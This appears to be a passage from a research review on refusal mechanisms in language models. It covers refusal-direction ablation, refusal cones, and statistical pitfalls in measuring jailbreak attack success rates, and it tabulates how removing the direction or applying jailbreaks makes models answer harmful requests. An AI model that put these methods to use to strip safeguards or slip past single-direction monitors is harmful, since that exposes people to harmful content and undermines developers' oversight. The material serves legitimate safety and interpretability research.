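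The three main results also match the three selection criteria: less refusal after removal, more refusal after addition, and little change elsewhere. But the later tests also show that an effect on the first token carries over to whole answers, to new requests and to a separate judge of harm. Arditi and colleagues also checked that removal does not merely block certain words, since the altered model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked.

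It also counts in the search's favour that it could have failed. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran the same selection on Qwen 2.5 7B and found only one candidate that met the conditions, so most differences in means evidently do not have this effect. The margins varied widely in Arditi and colleagues' own data. The chosen direction scored 7.68 on the addition test for Llama-3 8B but 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, barely above the cut-off of zero.

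Selecting a direction by intervention is a sensible way to find something that controls refusal. It is better than selecting one only because it correlates with refusal, since the model may not use that direction. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats selection by intervention as the standard that its own probe failed to meet. But evidence about what the direction is, or whether it is the only one, has to come from measurements that were not used to choose it.

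### What "necessary" means when a system prompt changes the result

Arditi and colleagues also tested permanently altered models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, but they reported results without one as well. All figures are ASRs in percent:

| Model | Original, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
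|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its default system prompt, Llama-2 70B still withheld harmful content on 95.6% of requests after the removal of the direction that was supposedly necessary for refusal. If we count withholding harmful content as refusal when calculating Barez and colleagues' necessity score, the direction scores 0.04 in this model and 0.78 in Qwen 7B. The table has no column for the original models without a system prompt, so how much removing the direction raises attack success in that condition is unknown.

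The wording of the prompts seems to explain little of the difference between the models. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, ASR fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, the altered Llama-2 7B averaged an ASR of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the altered Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They suspect that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

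A larger component along the same direction cannot explain the difference, because projection removes the whole component whatever its size. Whatever keeps the altered Llama-2 from complying must therefore lie outside that direction. The system prompt may switch on a second route to refusal. The refusal signal may also lie along a different direction when a system prompt is present, since the chat formats that Arditi and colleagues list contain none. Computing a new difference in means with the prompt in place could test this. Or the altered model may no longer refuse at all, and may instead follow the instruction to be safe by giving a harmless version of what the user asked for. ASR does not distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer, so a separate refusal rate for each condition would help here.

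Whether the direction is necessary therefore depends on the system prompt. Most of Llama-2's refusals depend on the direction when there is no system prompt, but most of its safe behaviour does not when the default prompt is used. This fits the case Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which either of two components is enough.

### Side effects and the drop in TruthfulQA

Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy fell in all 13 models by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

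Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the version with the refusal direction disabled suggested motives for a cover-up. Correcting a false premise and refusing a request might share a mechanism, in which case disabling refusal would itself lower the TruthfulQA score. Or the direction might contain something besides refusal, such as general caution.

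Results from Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the difference-in-means direction contains more than is needed to disable refusal. They found other directions using a method that also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 52.8 to 48.7, while removing one of their directions lowered it only to 51.0. The ASRs were 79.7% and 80.3% respectively. At least 2.3 points of the larger drop were therefore avoidable when disabling refusal.

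### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found their directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until its removal made the model answer harmful requests and its addition made the model refuse harmless ones. They compared the result with the difference in means on JailbreakBench, using the StrongREJECT judge, a language model trained to score how harmful an answer is:

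| Model | ASR, no intervention | ASR, difference in means removed | ASR, optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

The largest gap is 2.3 points. With 100 requests, an ASR near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points.

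They next looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They took N vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another and considered everything that can be built from them without negative amounts:

cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where each λ is at least 0 and not all are 0

In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of the plane, and in three it resembles the space in the corner of a room. The optimisation adjusted the b vectors so that directions throughout the cone would work. Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 directions from each cone, removed them one at a time and measured the ASR after each removal.

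They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. This figure depends on the lowest ASR accepted for a direction, because some sampled directions have lower ASR as the number of dimensions grows. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions had a much lower ASR at five dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, ASR fell faster in smaller models than in larger ones, perhaps because their residual streams have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5B model against 5,120 in the 14B).

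These samples have the same limitation as the original direction. The optimiser searched for directions with this effect, so a high ASR mostly confirms that the search succeeded. The existence of such regions is still a discovery, and it rules out the claim that only one direction in each model can have this effect.

### Why equal scores can hide different structures

Even if several directions affect refusal, refusal may not have several mechanisms. Two invented models illustrate this. In the relay model, an early layer writes a danger signal along direction A, and a later layer copies it to direction B, which triggers refusal. In the sum model, the network computes values along A and B separately and refuses when their sum exceeds 5. A typical harmful request gives 4 along A and 3 along B.

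Removing A stops refusal in both models, because the relay has nothing left to copy and the sum falls to 3. Removing B also stops refusal in both, because the relay loses its last step and the sum falls to 4. Removing a direction between A and B also stops refusal in both. A researcher who measured ASR after each removal would find two refusal directions at right angles, and a cone between them, in either model.

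Two other tests do separate the models:

| Test | Relay model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after removing A alone or B alone | High | High |
| Strength of B after removing A | Falls | Does not change |
| ASR after removing both | No higher than for one | Higher, because it also stops refusals with strong signals, such as A = 7 and B = 6 |

The high ASRs rule out the possibility that either A or B alone is enough for refusal, because removing just one of them would then leave the model refusing.

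Wollschläger and colleagues ran both of the more informative tests. They first optimised a direction at right angles to the difference in means. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so geometric separation did not make the two independent. They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Directions a and b have it if, at every layer l under consideration,

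cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, a) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after removing b, a)

and the same holds with a and b exchanged. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the model's activations express the other, even through effects that build up over many layers.

They then searched for directions that nearly satisfied this condition with respect to the difference in means and to one another. They found several whose removal gave a higher ASR than removing random vectors, but each new direction tended to work less well than the last. A prompt-based attack that suppressed one of them succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. Much of the unrestricted directions' effect may therefore come from their interaction with the difference in means, although the stricter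 condition also makes the search harder.

For the third test, they removed the independent directions from Gemma 2 2B in growing numbers. ASR rose with each further direction removed, and with four removed it exceeded the ASR from removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers gave no such gain. The sum model predicts this pattern. The result also shows that ASR can provide evidence about structure when researchers compare it across a planned set of removals.

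Removing more directions also removes more information unrelated to refusal, and Gemma 2 2B is small enough for this to matter, so the results still need to be compared with those from removing the same number of random directions together. The methods also share data, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained every optimised direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced by removing the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It also makes the near-equal ASRs weaker evidence of convergent validity, because the second method was trained on the first method's outputs.

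Some evidence on dimensionality comes from activations rather than ASR. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, needed to account for 80% of the variation among refused requests. Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse need many more components than refused harmful requests, and the leading component accounts for less of their variation. A single direction may therefore describe justified refusal better than mistaken refusal. But activations also vary with topic and phrasing, so the number of components does not measure the number of mechanisms.

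### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Arditi and colleagues' data could not show whether their direction represents refusal or harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so signals for harm and refusal would have risen and fallen together. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem. Most of the models in that study refused so often in ordinary conversation that the researchers could not reliably estimate a refusal direction, so they studied a harm direction instead.

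One of Arditi and colleagues' results favours the harm reading. Before base models receive the training that teaches refusal, their activations already lie much further along the refusal direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The direction therefore cannot be purely a refusal signal. Evidence from another model points the other way. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the base version of OLMo-3 to compute a separate direction, which had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat version's refusal direction. The two findings are compatible, since base models could separate harmful requests from harmless ones slightly along the chat model's direction and much more along others.

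A test of discriminant validity needs cases in which a model accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The model's hidden states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the last token before the answer. The earlier position thus seemed to reflect harm, and the later one the decision to refuse.

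Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusal rate. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

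The first half of this result is strong, because a direction that only triggered refusals would not produce "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. The second half is weaker, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a refusal-like word. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, a simultaneous push towards "No" could hide the change. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the refusal direction added, models also answered "No" about harmful requests. When a reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a related doubt, someone replying for the team accepted that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. Asking whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful, would help separate the two explanations.

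Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama-2. Two later papers describe a similar separation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the representations "partially distinct", and *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions diverge most in late layers. But all three papers took the harm direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from a later position, so a low cosine might come from the difference in position.

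*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the token that happened to end the instruction explained how far requests extended along the harm direction. If harmful requests in a dataset more often lack a final full stop, for example, part of the "harm direction" at that position will reflect punctuation. The paper concludes that the harm direction cannot serve as a comparison for isolating refusal. Zhao and colleagues sorted the same four kinds of request at both positions, so their clusters are less exposed to this objection than the cosine is.

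Other studies keep the position fixed. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) measured both signals just before the answer in 18 languages. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations often did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement at a single token and found a cosine of 0.10. Unrelated directions at that token could easily reach 0.41, so the cosine means little on its own. Removing the refusal direction was more informative, because it cut refusals from 25% to zero but left the rate on a moral judgement test almost unchanged, at 73% against 75%.

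*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same hazardous questions in open and multiple-choice form. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open form but almost never the multiple-choice form. For the questions it usually refused in open form, its activations had a cosine with the refusal direction of about 0.11 in that form and 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. In open form, the cosine was also higher for questions the model refused more often. If the direction represented only harm, the cosine should have stayed high in both formats, unless the multiple-choice format also stopped the model from detecting harm. Removing the direction barely changed which letter the model chose, so the direction did not simply encode the answer. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

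Together, these results make it likely that models represent harm and refusal at least partly separately, and that the usual refusal direction is more closely related to deciding to refuse than to recognizing harm.

### Whether a claim of mediation needs a unique direction

Defenders of the single-direction claim can accept that refusal cones exist. Saying that a direction mediates refusal means that harmful requests lead to refusal through it, which is compatible with other mediators. A letter may pass through two sorting offices, and closing either would stop it. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists", and finding other directions does not refute that. "Single" in their title can mean that one direction is enough, even if others exist.

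Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, adds that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, disabling it may not require removing several directions. Young compared ways of removing refusal in five pairs of older and newer model releases and found no uniform trend. The methods differ in several respects at once, so Young does not treat the comparison as a test of geometry. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model by adding any of them has much the same effect.

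The reply is sound as logic, but it makes the claim less informative. If many directions in a region pass the same test, passing it is weak evidence that the model itself uses any particular one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason to expect this when researchers add vectors. For small additions, let J describe how a change in the activations alters the output. If later layers ignore some vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

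J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and behaviour cannot show which of them represents the concept. The argument covers small additions and does not carry over directly to projection. Their experiments, on five traits such as politeness, are harder to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, which could also mean that neither had much effect.

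Dropping the claim that the refusal direction is unique does not resolve the system prompt problem either. If a direction mediates refusal, removing it should stop refusal wherever the claim applies, but in Llama-2 with its default system prompt, removal mostly failed to stop the model from withholding harmful content. A claim of mediation therefore has to state the conditions under which it holds. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, is an example of cautious practice. The researchers first validated each direction on new harmful and harmless requests, then compared its effect on responses to the disclosures with that of random directions of equal size.

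Someone can predict what a particular removal will do even if the refusal direction is not unique. But the lack of uniqueness is a problem for a developer who plans to monitor a model by watching one direction, because the model may refuse, or stop refusing, through a mechanism that the monitor does not cover.

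## How the choice of prompts and the number of attempts change the score

The ASRs for the refusal directions came from lists of 100 or 159 requests. Other requests, or several attempts at each, could have given very different figures. Comparisons of jailbreaks have the same problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues analysed in detail.

### What the score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival probabilities for all similar patients, which the trial can only estimate.

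An attack success rate (ASR) estimates α, the probability that a request drawn from a population of harmful requests gets a response that really meets the definition of success. To define α, researchers have to specify what counts as success, the population of requests, and the test conditions, such as the number of attempts.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, three-year survival on one treatment shouldn't be compared with two-year survival on another, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately estimates its underlying probability, α. This requires requests that represent the population and a judge that correctly applies the definition of success.

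Chouldechova and colleagues wrote these conditions for attacks that work through prompts, but they extend to an ablation, where the quantity of interest is a difference:

Δ = α(part ablated) − α(intact model)

Both terms of Δ are attack success probabilities. An ablated model's response to a request still either meets the definition of success or doesn't, so both conditions apply to each term. For example, if the intact model runs with a system prompt and the ablated model runs without one, Δ reflects both the ablation and the missing system prompt, and the comparison is incoherent.

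An attacker can keep trying, so it makes sense to measure whether a jailbreak works at least once in 50 attempts. There is no equally natural choice for the number of attempts when testing whether a head produces refusal.

### Counting any successful attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. An attack that optimises extra text for each request scored 0.31, and one that only varies how the model samples its words scored 0.89. But the comparison used one response per request for the first attack and the most promising of 392 for the second.

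If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 0.01 chance of answering a request on each independent attempt, the chance that it answers at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so the request will almost certainly count as a success. The scores of 0.31 and 0.89 therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

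Repeating requests can produce a high score even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. (Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it picks the most likely one.) For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a successful attack. In an earlier study that used the same requests but a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model.

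In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. When Llama 2 7B had one try at each of 50 plain requests, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal manual check found about 42%. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries, even if the model never produced harmful content.

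The number of attempts also changes how important a part of the model appears to be. Suppose that ablating a head raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 for every request:

| Attempts per request | ASR, intact model | ASR, head ablated | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 17.7 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 52.8 |
| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 |

The head does the same thing in every row, but a researcher who allowed 50 attempts would probably call it central to refusal, and one who allowed 392 might dismiss it.

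Real requests differ in p, and the ASR depends on how p is distributed among them. Ten requests with an average p of 0.2 give an ASR of 20% after 49 attempts if two always succeed and eight never do, but practically 100% if each succeeds a fifth of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift of this kind in Llama 2 13B. At most settings about 20% of single responses succeeded, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An ablation could have the same effect just by making a model more erratic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models p as an unknown quantity rather than a constant.

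*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a request as a success only if all k verdicts are "harmful". Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points, although the prompt set was very small. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came from the judge's randomness.

For testing a mechanism, the average success rate over all attempts is a better default than either rule. Its expected value doesn't depend on K, and extra attempts make the estimate more precise. Publishing results for each request also helps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single version of an attack fails on requests where other versions succeed. Two ablations with equal ASRs could likewise succeed on different requests, which would suggest that they affect different mechanisms.

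### Requests that aren't harmful

Many lists of "harmful" requests contain harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests mentioned above, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. One of the "adult content" requests asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten "political activities" requests, they found one that the model clearly could not fulfill without breaking OpenAI's policy at the time, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model could do something, and Llama 3 sometimes replied by asking for details. The study that introduced the requests had nevertheless reported ASRs above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks defeat the policy.

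Harmless requests in the prompt set can distort a test of a refusal mechanism in either direction. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests are harmless, and that the judge counts any real answer as a success. If the intact model already answers those 20, ablation can't raise their score, so an ablation that stops the model from refusing 60% of the harmful requests would raise the attack success rate (ASR) by only 48 percentage points. If the intact model wrongly refuses the 20 harmless requests, an ablation that stops those refusals would add 20 points without producing any harmful content. The added points would reflect a real fall in refusals but would not measure harmful compliance.

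*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) first screened 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and kept 296 as clearly harmful. The other 94, nearly a quarter, were unsuitable for measuring harmful compliance because they were dual-use, against a policy but not clearly harmful, or harmless.

### Seeds, temperature and wording

A model can respond differently to the same clearly harmful request on different attempts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices). A judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. The average across models was 24.9%, which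 fell to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as refusal.

Lowering the temperature reduces this instability but doesn't remove it. When only the seed varied, labels changed for 13–24% of requests at temperature 1 and for 5–12% at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the remaining changes at temperature 0 to small numerical differences between runs and to the judge, which sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

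Larsen also sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The self-harm sample is small, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, but that is still far below the copyright rate. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

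Models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. If a model grants a particular request at that rate and a researcher collects one answer before an ablation and one after, the answer will change from refusal to compliance by chance about 25% of the time, and from compliance to refusal equally often. Researchers therefore need to count changes in both directions. A change on a request that the model always refuses is much stronger evidence, but such requests may be too far from the threshold to reveal a partial weakening of refusal, so a good test also includes requests that the model sometimes grants.

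*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against using temperature 0 to avoid noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses or complies. At temperature 0, a 45% chance of complying becomes 0% and a 55% chance becomes 100%, so an ablation that raised the chance from 45% to 55% would look like a complete reversal.

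The wording of a request also affects the score. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused and reworded each one 25 times. The models refused about 95% of the reworded versions, but GPT-4o at least partly complied with at least one version of 27.7% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

GPT-4o's failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. It complied at least partly with 4.37% of the versions. If each of a request's 25 versions had had that chance independently, GPT-4o would have complied at least once for 1 − (1 − 0.0437)^25, or about 67%, of requests. The actual share was less than half of that. The content of the request mattered more than its wording. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16% of the versions that asked for ransomware text and with none that asked for malware code. However, some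 of the rewordings asked for a less detailed or more abstract answer, which changes the request itself. Heverin also chose requests that the models had already refused, and some of these might have succeeded on a second try with the original wording.

### Intervals, pairs and clusters

Miller gives the standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent requests as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 requests and a rate near 50%, this is 0.05, so the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about ±10 percentage points.

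That interval reflects both the choice of requests and the randomness of the answers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Collecting more answers to the same 100 requests can make the estimate for that set as precise as needed, but it can't remove the uncertainty about the wider population. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeated answers can reduce the variance by at most two thirds. Claims about refusal mechanisms almost always concern the wider population, so new requests are usually more useful than repeated answers.

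In an ablation study, researchers can test both versions of the model on the same requests, which makes a change in the score easier to detect. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests succeed before an ablation and 42 after it. Treated as two separate samples, these results give a rise of 12 points with an interval of about ±13, which includes zero. If the researchers compare the results request by request and find that 14 went from failure to success and 2 from success to failure, the interval narrows to about ±7.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* uses this paired design. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired analysis can. It helps much less if the intact model refuses nearly everything, because the baseline results then have almost no variation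 between requests to cancel out.

Counting paraphrases as separate observations can make a score look more precise than it is. If a list contains ten requests in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the researcher has only ten independent observations. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is then about ±31 points instead of ±10. Miller recommends standard errors that account for this clustering, and found that they were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors on real benchmarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

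### Splitting the variance among requests, answers and judges

Researchers can analyse all these sources of variation together using generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language-model ratings, explains that a researcher first decides what to measure and which conditions would be equally acceptable, such as other prompts, runs or judges. The researcher then runs a pilot study to estimate how much variance each condition contributes, and can use those estimates to predict the precision of any larger design.

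Here is an invented example. A team measures the average rise in success after ablating head H. In its pilot, both versions of the model answer each request several times, and several judges score every answer. The team finds a variance of 0.09 between requests, 0.12 between repeated answers to the same request, 0.0036 between judges' average verdicts, and 0.02 from judges disagreeing about particular requests. With N requests, R answers per request from each version and J judges,

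variance of the average rise = 0.09/N + 0.12/(N × R) + 0.0036/J + 0.02/(N × J)

This is a simplified form of an equation in Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The predicted intervals are:

| Requests | Answers per request | Judges | Verdicts per version of the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | ±15.1 points |
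| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | ±13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±12.1 points |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | ±8.2 points |

Only adding judges can reduce the variance between judges, so it matters even though it looks tiny. With 1,000 requests and one judge, a conventional calculation that ignores this variance would give an interval of about ±3 points instead of ±12. The narrower interval is correct if the team only wants to know what that judge would conclude, but it is far too narrow for a claim about harmful compliance that other reasonable judges should be able to confirm.

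Messing found something similar in real safety data, using 141 responses from four chat models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between responses within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Prompt wording accounted for under 0.5%, but "prompt" here means the instructions given to the judges, so this doesn't conflict with Heverin's results. The analysis used saved responses, so it doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly.

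A team that wants to rank 200 heads needs a different calculation. A judge that is equally harsh about every head doesn't change the ranking, so only errors that reorder the heads count. The tutorial's coefficient for this purpose is

generalisability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of reordering errors)

If the two variances are equal, the coefficient is 0.5, and much of the ranking is due to chance. Cutting the error variance to a quarter of its size raises the coefficient to 0.8. Messing points out that the coefficient doesn't measure whether the requests cover the right content or whether the judges are correct.

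### What a prompt set for testing a mechanism should contain

The test set should consist mainly of requests that were not used to find the mechanism. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks tested on the requests used to build them from attacks tested on new ones, and the same distinction applies to a direction or a head. The new requests must not be copies or near-duplicates of the old ones. Larsen, who combined two public test sets, removed near-duplicates as well as exact copies, because small changes of wording can hide an overlap. People should also check each request against a written policy before testing begins.

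Each request should appear in several wordings, and the intact and ablated models should receive the same ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a practical method, which paraphrases each request by machine-translating it into a distant language and back, checks whether the paraphrase keeps the original intent, and sends every model the same text. If an ablation works for only one wording of most requests, the ablated part may respond to phrasing more than to harm.

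Finally, the set needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Models sometimes refuse these too, and inconsistently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases to find cases where a model accepts one wording and rejects another with the same meaning. In an ablation study, look-alikes that the intact model answers well help detect damage, since the ablated model should answer them equally well. They also test the judge, which should never score an answer about a frozen program as a successful attack. If the ablated model starts to answer look-alikes that the intact model refuses, the ablated part contributes to mistaken refusals too, and may be responding to alarming words as well as to harmful intent.

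## How the choice of judge changes the score

Even when the requests and the answers stay the same, changing the judge can change the score a great deal. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied nine published types of jailbreak to 100 harmful requests and collected 900 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. Eight language models then graded the same responses with the same rubric, which has four categories: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The compliance rate corresponds to ASR, and the non-refusal rate covers everything except refusals. Both are in percent:

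| Grader | Compliance | Non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 58.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 58.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 61.2 |

The highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest. (In percentage points the two ranges are about equal, at 23.8 and 23.0.)

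A high rate of agreement with another judge can hide this problem. Llama 3.1 8B judged 900 responses from a second model, Gemma 3 12B, and labelled none of them compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as the reference, labelled 128 compliant. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the responses. Gemini had labelled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed almost as often.

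Llama 3.1 8B labeled 96 of those 128 answers as evasion and 32 as refusal. The rubric lists fiction, role play and educational overviews as typical forms of evasion, and several jailbreaks are requests for harmful content in those forms. Among the Qwen responses, Gemini found 26 compliant answers to requests framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B counted none of the 26 as compliance, Llama 3.3 70B two, and gpt-oss-20b all of them. Bin Safi suspects that small models answering with a single word rely on surface cues, but did not test this by changing the grading prompt. Size can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than a model from the same family more than five times as large. Even without the three smallest graders, the compliance rate on the Qwen responses ranges from 12.2% to 24.8%.

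### Rulings, benchmarks and human readers

Even with a capable grader, the score depends on how people define the categories. After Claude Opus 5 had labelled the Qwen responses, Bin Safi made three decisions that together raised Qwen's non-refusal rate by 16.3 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%. Some responses answered the opposite question, such as how to protect card data when the request was how to steal it. Counting these as evasion instead of refusal added 8.9 points. Reconciling the labels from three separate grading sessions added 8.2 points, and a rule for empty answers subtracted 0.8. The compliance rate changed little, from 21.8% to 22.0%.

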